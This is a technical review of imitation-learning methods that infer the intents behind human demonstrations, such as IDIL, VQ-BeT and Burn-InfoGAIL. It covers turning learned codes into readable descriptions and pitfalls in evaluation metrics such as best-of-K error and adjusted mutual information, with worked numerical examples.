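InfoGAIL keeps one code for the whole run. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, let the intent change. Someone emptying a table, for example, may intend to pick up the red block, then the green one. Their model has a policy π(a | s, z) and a switching rule p(zₜ | sₜ, zₜ₋₁), which gives the probability of each intent from the situation and the previous intent. Jain and Argall fixed the chance of a switch at 10%, whereas IDIL learns it. Training repeats three steps:

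1. For each demonstration, find the most probable sequence of intents under the current model.
2. Treat these guesses as correct labels and refit the policy, with the intent as part of the situation.
3. Refit the switching rule in the same way, with the intent as the thing to choose.

For the refitting, Seo and Unhelkar use IQ-Learn, an imitation method that has no discriminator but in this case still practises in the environment.

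To find the most probable sequence of intents, the program goes through the demonstration once and, at each step, keeps only the best sequence ending in each intent. With 4 intents and 100 steps, this takes about 1,600 comparisons instead of one for each of the 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Suppose a driver takes two steps that suit destination A and then one that suits B. Each step has probability 0.8 under the destination it suits and 0.2 under the other, and the driver switches destination with probability 0.1 at each step. For the third step, staying with A scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and switching to B scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the program labels the step A and treats it as noise. If the fourth step also suits B, staying with A for both steps scores 0.18² = 0.032, while switching at the third step scores 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.058. The program then labels the fourth step B and changes the third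 step's label to B.

Training then treats that labelling as certain, although staying with A is more than half as probable as the chosen labelling. This means early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Seo and Unhelkar prove that the loss doesn't rise if the updates are small and the model's estimates of the demonstrators' behaviour roughly agree, but training may still settle on a poor labelling. They also note that models with different intents can produce the same observable behaviour, so matching the actions doesn't show which intents are right.

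IDIL was tested on how well it recovers intents after receiving the true intents for 20% of the training demonstrations. Option-GAIL, an adversarial method that also allows changes of intent, received the same labels. The table shows the share of test steps for which each method inferred the correct intent.

| Task | Chance | Option-GAIL | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three landmarks in any order | 33% | 44% | 93% |
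| Visit five landmarks in any order | 20% | 20% | 83% |
| Move boxes to a truck, scripted demonstrations | 25% | 38% | 62% |
| Move boxes with a robot teammate, human demonstrations | 20% | 38% | 60% |

IDIL did much better than chance on every task, but on the human demonstrations it still inferred the wrong intent at two in five steps. These figures also don't show how well it can recover intents without any labels.

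For demonstrations without labels, Seo and Unhelkar report task reward. On the task with five landmarks, IDIL earned 27.9, compared with 40.1 for the demonstrator and −10.9 for IQ-Learn, which doesn't represent intents. On the human box-moving task, IQ-Learn earned −65.6 and IDIL −68.3, both close to the demonstrators' −67.6. So a policy doesn't need to represent people's intents to do this task as well as they do.

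### Training on the best of several guesses

Tamar, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2018), in *Imitation Learning from Visual Data with Multiple Intentions*, use neither an encoder nor a discriminator. Like a diffusion policy, their network takes random numbers as an extra input, and these stand for the intent. Rohanimanesh, Tamar and Chow (2022), in *Computerized Imitation Learning from Visual Data with Multiple Intentions*, a patent on the method, give the training rule:

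1. Draw *n* random intents.
2. Predict the demonstrated action under each one and calculate the loss.
3. Sort the intents by loss.
4. Update the network using only the *k* intents with the lowest loss. With k = 1, only the best guess counts.

Suppose two fixed intents currently predict steering angles of −5 and +5 degrees. Training on a driver who steers −20 moves only the first prediction, because it is closer, and training on a driver who steers +20 moves only the second. Over time the predictions approach −20 and +20. If training updated both predictions for every driver, both would end up at the drivers' average, zero.

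In the robot version, each random intent sets weights on features of the camera image. A feature may represent the position of one object, so the weights can determine which object the robot reaches for. Tamar and colleagues report that the method reliably learned the different behaviours in reaching tasks on a real robot.

The rule is good at keeping rare intents, but it distorts how common they are. Suppose 10% of drivers pass on the right, and a share *p* of the random numbers leads to a right pass. With k = 1, a large error occurs only when none of the *n* draws leads to the demonstrated side, which has probability

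0.9pⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ.

With two draws, this is lowest at p = 0.10, the true share, but with five draws it is lowest at 0.37, and with ten at 0.44. A robot trained with ten draws would pass on the right almost half the time. The random numbers are suitable for proposing intents, but how often they produce each intent is not a reliable estimate of its probability.

### Codebooks of short movements

VQ-BeT, a robot-learning method from 2024, represents behaviour with a codebook, a learned list of typical short movements. An autoencoder compresses each chunk of demonstrated actions to the nearest entries. A second network uses the recent situations to predict the probability of each entry and a small correction to the movement. In the yard, the codebook might contain steering angles of −20 and +20 degrees. An angle of −18 degrees would be represented by the entry −20 and a correction of +2. Like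 Hsiao and colleagues' categories, separate entries avoid the invalid codes that can lie between two modes.

Each codebook entry describes only a short movement, and a driver uses many entries on the way to a single destination, so the size of the codebook doesn't measure the number of intents.

Some recent work gives *z* a meaning even further from intent. *Imitation from Heterogeneous Demonstrations using Grounded Latent-Action World Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of robot demonstrations with recordings from other sources that lack action labels. "Heterogeneous" refers to the sources, not the demonstrators' aims. The model infers *z* from how the scene changes from one moment to the next, so two actions with the same effect get the same *z*. This helps a robot learn from recordings of other devices, but pushing a cup aside to reach the sugar gets the same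 *z* as pushing it because you want it moved.

### Learning from fixed recordings

When the demonstrators are doctors or students, an imitation learner usually can't practise, because its mistakes would affect real people. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) collects methods, first published between 2023 and 2025, that work from fixed recordings.

EM-EDM is a mixture model like those used in inverse reinforcement learning, with the number of groups, K, set in advance, but it refits a policy for each group directly instead of a reward function. To do this without a simulator, it uses the policy network itself to estimate which situations the policy would reach.

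The probability that a demonstration belongs to a group can approach 0 or 1 in long recordings. If one group's policy makes each action 10% more likely than another's does, even odds become about 117 to 1 in its favour after 50 actions. A small but consistent error in a policy can therefore make the intent seem nearly certain.

Islam applied EM-EDM to 53 students who had learned well with a tutoring program. Before each problem, the students chose whether to study a worked example, solve the problem alone or solve it together with the program. EM-EDM predicted these choices better than four other imitation methods, including the same method with a single group. It also did better than two reinforcement learning policies trained on 1,819 and 2,716 student records. These results support the assumption that the students followed different strategies, but the scores only measure how well each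 method predicted choices, and nobody checked whether the groups matched what the students wanted.

A related method, THEMES, allows the demonstrator's aim to change partway through a recording. It divides each recording into segments, groups similar segments and learns a policy for each group. In tests on one educational and three clinical datasets, it outperformed methods that assume a single aim throughout.

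### How the methods compare

| Method | Must someone give the number of intents? | Can the intent change midway? | Does it need to practise in the environment? | Does it give a probability for each intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | Yes, for a categorical code | No | Yes | Yes, from a network trained on the policy's own behaviour |
| Hausman and colleagues | Yes, for a categorical code | Only if someone changes the code | Yes | Yes, from the same kind of network |
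| GSD | No, the code is continuous | No | Yes | It gives a bell curve over codes |
| IDIL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training keeps only the most probable sequence |
| Tamar and colleagues | No | Only with a new random draw | No | No |
| VQ-BeT | It needs a codebook size | The movement code can change with each chunk | No | Only for short movements |
| EM-EDM | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| THEMES | Yes, as a number of groups | Yes | No | Yes, for each stretch |

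Of these methods, only Bighashdel and colleagues' restaurant process both finds the number of separate intents and gives a usable probability for each. However, it has to learn a reward function for each intent, and it assumes that each demonstration has only one intent.

The probabilities that IDIL lacks are easier to add. A filter like Jain and Argall's needs only a policy and a switching rule, and IDIL has both, so a robot could use them to update the probability of every intent at each step. Those probabilities would still depend on intents that IDIL learned by treating its best estimates as certain.

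## How does a learned code become a description of intent that people can read?

A CVAE might assign a driver the code z = 3. The decoder can use that code to predict how the driver will steer, but nobody can check whether "3" is right. People can check a description like "heading for B" by asking the driver or seeing where the driver goes. In this section, intent means whatever the finished description names, from a way of pressing on a table to a task on a phone.

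People usually name a code by generating behaviour from it, watching the result and describing what they see. This works when each code produces one obvious behaviour, such as reaching for one of four targets. It often fails when the code is a list of continuous numbers.

### Why the recordings can't supply the names

Suppose a model of the yard uses z = 1 for drivers bound for A and z = 2 for drivers bound for B. Swapping the two values in the prior, the encoder and the decoder leaves every prediction unchanged. The probability of a left pass, for example, is still 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The two numberings therefore fit any set of recordings equally well. This is harmless, since someone can watch a few generated drives and write "A" next to the right code.

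Continuous codes cause more trouble. Let z₁ be the driver's speed and z₂ the room the driver leaves, each with its own standard normal prior. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new codes are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first recovers z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 produces exactly the same behaviour as before. But raising u₁ by 1 raises both speed and room by 0.71, so neither "speed" nor "room" is the right name for u₁.

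The ELBO can still be slightly better for some rotations of the code than for others, because the usual Gaussian encoder outputs a separate spread for each number and no correlations between the numbers. Training may therefore lead to particular axes, but these result from the form of the encoder and need not be ones people have words for.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks a single factor, such as speed. They showed that if the prior treats two or more numbers as independent, there are infinitely many ways to transform the codes so that every new number depends on every old one, while the distribution of the codes stays the same. The transformation needn't be a rotation, and the result also holds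 for uniform priors, which a rotation would change. A suitable decoder can undo the transformation, so the entangled and disentangled models produce identical data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not be enough to tell them apart.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues don't conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Exploiting it requires an assumption in the model that biases it toward certain solutions, and an assumption about the data under which the favored solution is the true one.

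They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. The images showed objects, whereas a demonstration is a sequence of steps. Knowing that neighbouring steps probably share an intent may supply some of the missing information.

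### A few labels from the demonstrator

The most direct way to make a learned code readable is to label the demonstrations, and a demonstrator may not have to give many labels. In *Separating Manners of Execution of Forceful Tasks when Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, Hristov and Ramamoorthy taught a robot to dab a table with a sponge near a red cube. They recorded 200 demonstrations by remote control and gave each a single label from one of five pairs: left or right, front or behind, soft or hard, short or long, quick or slow. One label per demonstration is realistic, because a person who says "this is how you press softly" probably isn't thinking about whether the press was also quick.

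Their model is a CVAE whose code has eight numbers. Five of these belong to the five pairs of labels, and three are free to capture anything else. For each pair, a small classifier has to predict the label from that pair's number alone. The loss is

loss = α × trajectory error + β × KL + γ × label error,

with α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 25. The label error applies only to the pair that has a label, so most classifiers learn nothing from any given demonstration, and the large γ partly makes up for that.

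The label error rules out the rotated codes. Rotating force into speed would leave the trajectory error unchanged, but the soft-or-hard classifier would receive a mixture of force and speed and make more mistakes.

To produce a soft dab, the program draws the force number from a bell curve fitted to the values that the classifier associates with "soft", and draws the unspecified numbers from the prior. The force number is continuous, so some soft dabs can be softer than others. Hristov and Ramamoorthy generated 100 motions for each label in each of five new scenes and used simple rules to check whether each motion matched its label.

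| Requested dab | Matches, trained without labels | Matches, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 5% | 92% |
| Hard | 95% | 100% |
| Long | 59% | 90% |
| Short | 96% | 100% |
| Quick | 52% | 70% |
| Slow | 93% | 95% |

The model trained without labels pressed hard about 95% of the time whichever label it received, so its high score for "hard" means little. Accuracy for the four positions around the cube was already 80–96% without labels and rose to 87–99% with them. These results are for generated motions, which nobody ran on the robot. The labels also describe only where and how the demonstrator dabbed, and the three free numbers still have no names.

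### Descriptions written by a vision-language model

Hiring people to label a large video collection is expensive. A vision-language model, which takes images or video and outputs text, can write the descriptions instead.

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IGRD*, use such descriptions to teach robots from videos of people. For each video, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an instruction that identifies the objects, for example which cup to pour from and which teapot to fill. It also writes what the researchers call the action intent, a sequence of terms chosen from six directions of movement, "grasp" and "release". Robot recordings already come with instructions and exact positions, so a simple rule supplies their action intent. It names the direction in which the gripper moved furthest between two moments, and adds "grasp" or "release" if the gripper closed or opened significantly.

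Professional annotators checked samples of Gemini's output and judged 96.7% of instructions, 96.4% of grasp labels and 82.4% of movement labels correct. Annotators corrected the remaining errors before training. Xia and colleagues count the rule-based labels as 100% accurate, but only because the rule defines the right answer. If a gripper moves 10 centimetres left and 9 up, the rule outputs "move left". If the gripper wipes a table and returns to where it started, the rule misses the wiping.

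The trained policy outputs the action intent first, then four unnamed codes, and a decoder turns those codes into arm movements. On 10,000 robot recordings not used in training, the policy predicted the rule's direction 78.6% of the time and the gripper state 92.8% of the time. When people judged whether 200 of the predictions made sense, they accepted 85.5% of the directions and 94.0% of the gripper states. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to diagonal movements, where either "up" or "left" can be a reasonable answer.

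The text helped mainly during training. In simulated tasks, success fell only from 91.3% to 89.6% when the policy no longer output the action intent before the codes. With that step and one other component already removed, learning the codes without the text lowered success from 87.7% to 71.1%. The decoder works from the codes, so the "move left" that a person reads influences the arm only indirectly. "Move left, grasp" is also a readable name for a movement, much like an entry in VQ-BeT's codebook, and it fits both someone who wants a drink and someone clearing the table.

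In *Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "intention" to mean a network's internal state rather than text. They cut human videos into 2.2 million short clips, and Gemini wrote a description of the action in each. Their network, the "intention expert", takes an image, an instruction and a planned path, and learns to generate the matching hand movement. A second network uses the intention expert's internal state to control the robot.

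Adding the intention expert improved control, raising average success on four simulated tasks from 52.1% to 62.7%. However, a person can inspect only a predicted movement of the wrist and fingers. On held-out first-person videos, the full model's wrist position was off by 13.6 centimetres on average, compared with 15.4 for the better of two earlier systems.

### Searching for a concept that fits

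Sometimes people have a few demonstrations of a new intent but no sentence that describes it. *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (Netanyahu et al., 2024) starts with a diffusion model trained on pairs of behaviours and descriptions. A language model converts each description into a vector, called a concept. The diffusion model, G, learns to generate the behaviour τ from the concept *c* and the starting situation s₀.

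They then freeze G and search for the concept that makes three to five new demonstrations most probable:

c* = arg max_c E[log G(τ | c, s₀)].

The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it using the gradient of the diffusion model's prediction error, while the model's parameters stay fixed. This resembles inverse planning, but it uses a learned generator instead of a planner and searches a continuous space of concepts instead of a list of goals. The method can also fit several vectors at once, each with its own weight. In a shape-arranging task, two vectors produced the correct new arrangement 77% of the time, compared with 49% for one.

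In the main test with shapes, where the training descriptions covered only "right of" and "above", the method got new relations such as "diagonal to" right 82% of the time. Giving the same generator a sentence that described the new relation worked only 20% of the time. The generator probably did badly because it had learned from so few kinds of sentence, so the result doesn't show that words are a poor way to express these relations. The method did worst on placing shapes around a circle, at 44%. The researchers assume that a new concept lies among the old ones, and they think this one was too far from the training concepts.

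The concept vector is useful to the generator, but people can't read it. It lies in the same space as the vectors for sentences but may not correspond to any sentence. The closest training sentences hint at its meaning, but they can mislead. When a new arrangement combined two known relations, sometimes each of the two vectors captured one relation, but in other cases a single vector captured both.

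### Inferring a computer user's goal from the screen

Phones and web browsers are convenient for testing written descriptions of intent, because existing datasets pair recorded actions with the task someone was carrying out. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch (2024) proposed giving a model the screens and actions from these datasets and having it write the task. The descriptions were scored on whether they paraphrased the real task. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people.

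Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, split the job in two so that a model small enough for a phone could do it. The model first summarises each screen and action separately. Any speculation about the user's purpose goes into a separate field, which the program deletes. A second model then combines the summaries into one description. At first, this model invented details because the correct answers in its training data contained facts missing from the summaries. The researchers fixed this by removing those facts from the training answers.

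The descriptions were scored by breaking them into facts and comparing those with the facts in the true task. Suppose the true task is to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the model writes that the user wants a morning flight to Los Angeles. The true task has three facts (a flight, Los Angeles, Friday), and so does the model's version (a flight, Los Angeles, morning). Two facts match, so precision (the share of the model's facts that are correct) and recall (the share of the true facts that the model included) are both 67%. The F1 score combines the two. On web tasks, the small model scored 0.75 with the two-stage method and 0.66 when it reasoned through the whole recording at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.73.

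Some goals can't be seen in the recording. One person had to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there weren't any, so the recording contains no deletion. In other cases, several motives fit the same recording. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user who may have picked a flight for its price or its departure time. They report that descriptions written by different people matched in only 80% of web recordings and 76% of phone recordings, and suggest treating these rates as a practical upper limit.

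Experts wrote new descriptions for 100 phone recordings, and the two-stage method scored 0.70 against these, compared with 0.60 against the original labels. Some of the original labels were faulty. But the experts, like the method, worked from the recordings, so the higher score partly measures agreement between observers with the same evidence.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions of intent written by the users themselves. Over two months in 2024, 90 people used their phones as usual and typed a short statement of their intention when the phone detected a switch between apps. Models then had to divide the stream of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. After training on this data and on synthetic examples, the best model divided the stream perfectly, but its descriptions had an average similarity of only 0.50 to the users' own statements.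 The best model without that training, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.32. These figures come from later recordings of people who were also in the training data, and newer models might do better.

The similarity score compares vectors that represent the meaning of each text, with 1 as a perfect match, so 0.50 doesn't mean half the descriptions were right. It also isn't designed to catch small but important differences. "Book the cheapest flight to Boston" and "book the earliest flight to Boston" would probably score as very similar, although they differ in the motive, which may be what someone wants to know. Yan and colleagues also report BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, but Cohen and colleagues avoid it because earlier work found it agrees poorly with human judgements of whether two intents match.

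All these descriptions concern what the user has already done. *FC-MIR* (2025) also covers recordings that stop partway, such as one that ends after a restaurant search, when the user might next check either locations or prices. For these recordings, better summaries of the user's actions so far were associated with better predictions of the next actions.

### What a single sentence leaves out

After the driver in the yard passed on the left and turned right, the posterior was 0.69 for B and 0.31 for A. "The driver is heading for B" is the best single-sentence description, but it leaves out the 0.31 probability of A. The reader can't tell whether B is only somewhat more likely than A or nearly certain, and a system that keeps only the sentence can't update its estimate correctly when it gets new evidence.

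In the flight example, suppose the recording makes price 60% likely as the motive and departure time 40%. The user then turns down a cheaper flight that leaves at five in the morning. If someone who cares about price would do this with probability 0.1, and someone who cares about time with probability 0.6, multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.06 for price and 0.24 for time. The probability of departure time therefore rises to 80%. A system that had stored only "wants the cheapest flight" could not make this update, because it would have no other motive to consider.

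If someone writes the list of goals in advance, the goals have names from the start, and it is easy to keep a probability for each one. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) computes these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using both an instruction and the actions of two cooperating agents as evidence. The true goal may again be missing from the list.

A language model can write the list as it goes. In Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, the model keeps four written hypotheses about what a person in a story is thinking. The method, thought-tracing, repeats these steps:

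1. The model updates each hypothesis to fit the latest events.
2. For each hypothesis, it rates how likely the person's latest action would be, on a six-level scale from "very likely" (around 90%) to "very unlikely" (below 10%).
3. The program rescales these ratings so that the four weights add up to 1.
4. If most of the weight is on one or two hypotheses, the program redraws all four in proportion to their weights. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model paraphrases them.

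This is close to the particle method that Koley and colleagues used for their airship, with sentences as the particles. However, each weight depends only on the latest action, and earlier evidence has an effect only through the redrawing and rewriting of hypotheses. Paraphrasing also varies the wording but not the intent, so four versions of "wants the cheapest flight" are still one hypothesis. At the end, the model merges each step's hypotheses into one weighted summary, which leaves out their probabilities.

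Kim and colleagues tested whether the summaries helped models answer questions about people searching a house for an object. With the summaries alone, all four models answered more questions correctly about the person's beliefs but fewer about the person's goal. GPT-4o's score on goals, for example, fell from 39.8% to 37.8%. The summaries in their published example are mostly about where the person thinks the object is, which may be why they helped only with beliefs.

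The rating step can also be used on its own. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to estimate whether an action is likely for a person with a stated goal and beliefs. This provides the likelihood for Bayes' rule without requiring a planner, but the result is only as accurate as the model's estimates of how people behave.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that takes screenshots and writes many statements about the user, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. It keeps these statements separate. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, "is invited to a friend's wedding" gets 1.0 and "needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4. Each statement comes with the observations behind it and a written explanation, so the user can check where it came from.

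Each of these confidences is a separate judgement, so together they don't form a posterior over competing explanations. Both statements about the wedding can be true, and their confidences needn't add up to 1. The confidence of 0.4 leaves 0.6 for everything else, but the system doesn't split that 0.6 between a user who already owns a suit and one who isn't going. To get those probabilities, it would have to write out the competing explanations and compare how well each one predicts what the user does next.

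## How are intent predictions tested on held-out demonstrations?

A model can score well on its training demonstrations by memorising them, so researchers test it on demonstrations held out from training. The score depends on which demonstrations they hold out, what input the model receives, and how they compare its predictions with what the person did. There is no standard procedure, and Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* that this makes methods hard to compare. In this section, intent means a known label, such as a driver's style, where there is one. Otherwise it means the mode, such as the side on which someone passes an obstacle.

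### Choosing what to hold out

The simplest sound method is to hold out whole recordings, or episodes, at random. This tests whether the model can predict intent in new recordings of the same people in the same places. Holding out single frames makes the test too easy, because at 30 frames a second, the training data will contain frames almost identical to the held-out ones.

Even when the data is split by episode, a model can score well by recognising people. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that people are consistent, so someone who walks to the right around an obstacle today will probably do so tomorrow. Suppose ten drivers each cross the yard ten times, five of them always on the left and five always on the right. A model that recognises each driver by their usual speed can predict every held-out run by these ten, but it has only a 50% chance of predicting which side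 a new driver will take. Accuracy on the same ten drivers is the relevant measure if the robot will always work with the same people, but if it will meet strangers, the test has to hold out every recording of some people.

Holding out a scene tests whether what the model has learned about how people move applies in a new place. ETH and UCY, two standard collections of pedestrian recordings, together contain five sets of paths, and researchers usually train on four and test on the fifth. *Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) notes that some people in the set called Hotel walk in a different direction from most people in the other four. A model that has learned the usual direction from those four will do badly on Hotel. Two of the other sets come from the same camera at different times, so holding out one of them doesn't test the model on a new place.

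Holding out a whole task is usually the hardest test, since the model may have no code for the right intent. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robot policies on five tasks not used in training, and many almost never succeeded.

### Keeping the answer out of the encoder

A common error in testing a CVAE is to give the held-out actions to the encoder and then measure how well the decoder reproduces them, which tests reconstruction rather than prediction. Suppose *z* represents the side in the yard example. The encoder maps a recording of a left pass to the code for "left", and the decoder steers left. The model reproduces the correct side for every held-out driver, although before the swerve it has only a 50% chance of predicting it.

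To test prediction, the program must either draw *z* from the prior, as a robot would, or give the encoder only the opening part of the demonstration and score the predictions for the rest. For example, an encoder that receives the pass may help predict the destination, as long as it doesn't also receive the turn that follows.

The complete ELBO is still a fair score, even though calculating it involves the encoder. In this example the reconstruction error is zero, but identifying the side adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, through the KL term. That total is the correct loss for a model that gives each side a probability of one half. The score is fair only when the KL weight, β, is 1. At β = 0.01, the same model would score 0.007 and appear nearly perfect.

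Future information can also leak into the model's input before the network runs. *MGF* (2024) describes such a bug in early code for Trajectron++, a program that forecasts the paths of pedestrians and vehicles. The code applied the function np.gradient to the whole path. This function estimates the rate of change at a point from its neighbours on both sides, so the last observed speed depended on the next position, which the model is supposed to predict. Fixing the bug typically makes scores significantly worse, and several later studies built on the code had also benefited from the bug.

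### Log-likelihood and calibration

Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what the person did. If a driver passes on the left, a model that assigned this a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that assigned it 0.2 scores 1.61. The expected score is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Held-out log-likelihood is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

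For a CVAE with a categorical code, the program can calculate p exactly by adding up p(z | s) π(a | z, s) over all the codes. With a continuous code it usually has to settle for the ELBO, which can rank two models wrongly. Suppose one model has a true log-likelihood of −1.0 and a bound of −1.5, and another has a true log-likelihood of −1.2 and a bound of −1.3. The second has the better bound only because its encoder is closer to its exact posterior. A tighter estimate draws K codes from the encoder and calculates

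p(a | s) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(zₖ | s) π(a | zₖ, s) / q(zₖ | a, s).

Dividing by q cancels the advantage of drawing codes from an encoder that has received the answer. The estimate gets closer to the true value as K grows.

For continuous actions, p is a density, so its value depends on the units. Expressing a position on the ground in centimetres instead of metres adds 9.2 to the log-loss without changing the prediction, so a log-loss such as −1.14 can be compared only with others in the same units.

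Calibration means that events to which a model gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Researchers check this by grouping predictions by their stated probability and counting how often each group came true. A calibrated model can still be useless. In the yard, for example, half the drivers go to A, so a model that always gives A a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated. A model that uses the side of the pass gives A 80% or 20%, which is also calibrated and much more informative. Log-loss, which is lower for better predictions, is 0.69 for the first model and 0.50 for the second.

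### How the best of 20 guesses can favour the wrong model

Many forecasting studies score predictions by distance instead of probability. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole path, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end. Both penalise a model for predicting a valid path that the person didn't take. Best-of-K error avoids this by drawing K predictions and scoring only the closest one, but it ignores the probability the model assigned to each path.

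Suppose 90% of people go left. Model A gives left and right 50% each, and model B correctly gives them 90% and 10%. With 20 samples, A misses the true direction only if all 20 go the other way, which has a probability of about one in a million. B's chance of a miss is

0.9 × 0.1²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

| Samples drawn | A misses the true direction | B misses the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18% |
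| 2 | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% |

With four or more samples, the score favours the wrong model, A, over B. With 20 samples, the model with the best possible score gives left a probability of only 53%. Tamar and colleagues' training rule distorted the frequency of rare intents for the same reason. Log-loss, where lower is better, ranks the two models correctly, with 0.69 for A and 0.33 for B.

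Best-of-K error can still show whether a model can produce the path a person took. But a robot also needs the probability of each path to decide how much room to leave on each side.

### Comparing codes with known intents

If the true intents are known, the obvious score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model picks the right one. Accuracy should be compared with chance, as in the tests of IDIL, and with the score from always guessing the most common intent, since a model that always answers "left" is 90% accurate when 90% of people go left.

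An experimenter can know a person's intent by assigning it. In *Inferring intent from behavior*, Fitch and Kvam (2023) had people steer a ship on a screen with a goal that changed from trial to trial, such as colliding with another ship, avoiding it or herding it to a location. Neural networks used the ships' movements to predict the goal, and were well above chance and more accurate overall than human observers.

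Accuracy doesn't apply directly to codes without names, because nothing says whether code 3 should mean "aggressive" or "passive". Adjusted mutual information (AMI) avoids this by measuring how much the codes reveal about the labels, whatever the codes are called:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (H − E[I]).

I is the mutual information between codes and labels. H is the average of their two entropies, though some versions use the larger of the two. E[I] is the expected mutual information when the codes are randomly shuffled. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

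The correction for chance matters most when there are many codes and few recordings. If every recording has its own code, the codes identify every label perfectly. They would still do so if they were shuffled among the recordings, so the AMI is 0.

A score between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret. Suppose four driving styles are equally common and the model merges them into two pairs, each with its own code. In a large dataset, I is 0.69 nats, and the entropies of the codes and styles are 0.69 and 1.39 nats. The AMI is then 0.67 if normalized by the average entropy, or 0.5 if normalized by the larger one.

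### Predicting the next move in a cooking game

*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Behavioral Intent Prediction* (Mannering, Ford and colleagues, 2024) tested a CVAE on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. The CVAE has recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next. The data came from 39 pairs of people, and the model learned from one player in each pair. It was trained on 13,410 steps and tested on 2,000.

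Nobody had recorded what the players intended, so the researchers defined eight events, such as picking up an onion or dropping off a soup, and labelled all the moves leading up to an event with that event as the player's intent. Eight of the 16 numbers in the CVAE's code learned to match these labels, and the other eight were not tied to any label. The label loss used codes drawn from the prior, so the model had to infer the event from the game situation without the player's action.

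After training, a program grouped the codes into clusters and assigned each new step to one of them. A step's score was the share of events in its cluster that matched the event that followed the step. The CVAE's median score was 0.49, compared with 0.34 for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that learned to predict the events directly. The CVAE also changed its prediction less often as the event approached. Its median score on a measure of these changes was 0.31, compared with 0.97 for the LSTM.

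The clusters are less convincing. The CVAE produced only five clusters for the eight kinds of event, and one of them contained 54 of the 102 test events, including events of five kinds. Mannering and colleagues report an average purity of 0.90 for the CVAE and 0.86 for the LSTM, where a cluster is pure if it contains only one kind of event. But that average gives a cluster with a single event as much weight as the one with 54. Weighting the clusters by size reverses the ranking, with an average purity of about 0.74 for the CVAE and 0.80 for the LSTM.

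The labels are also only guesses at intent. If a player sets off for an onion but picks up a dish on the way, the rule labels the dish as the intent for the whole walk. Mannering and colleagues describe the split by number of steps, not by pair, so it's unclear how well the model would predict the intent of new players.

### Recognising a driver's style from five seconds

*Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses programs as drivers, so the true intents are known. Each simulated car drove on an oval track in one of four styles: aggressive, passive, speeding or tailgating. Cars of the same style also differed in their preferred speed. The training set had 960 demonstrations and the test set had 480, each five seconds long.

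Burn-InfoGAIL adapts InfoGAIL to situations where a system takes over from a driver midway. InfoGAIL draws a random code at the start of each run, which may not suit the driver it takes over from. Burn-InfoGAIL instead infers the code from the driver's last few seconds of driving, called the "burn-in". A network predicts a code for each recorded moment, and the policy continues the drive using the most common one.

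During training, the network assigns each driver a code and then has to infer that code from the policy's driving. It can do this perfectly by assigning every driver the same code, which happened in one experiment and gave an AMI of 0. Kuefler and Kochenderfer prevented this by rewarding the network for using all the codes equally often, which suited their data because they assumed the four driving styles were equally common.

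| Method | AMI with the true styles |
|---|---|
| K-means clustering of the recordings | 0.00 |
| InfoGAIL | 0.16 |
| VAE, then K-means clustering of its codes | 0.24 |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 0.38 |
| Classifier trained on the true styles | 0.95 |

The classifier scored 0.95, so five seconds of driving contain nearly all the information needed to identify the style. The unsupervised methods' low scores therefore come mostly from the methods themselves rather than from ambiguity in the recordings. Even Burn-InfoGAIL's 0.38 was partly due to the labels, because Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested the trained model with the highest AMI, which is computed using the true styles.

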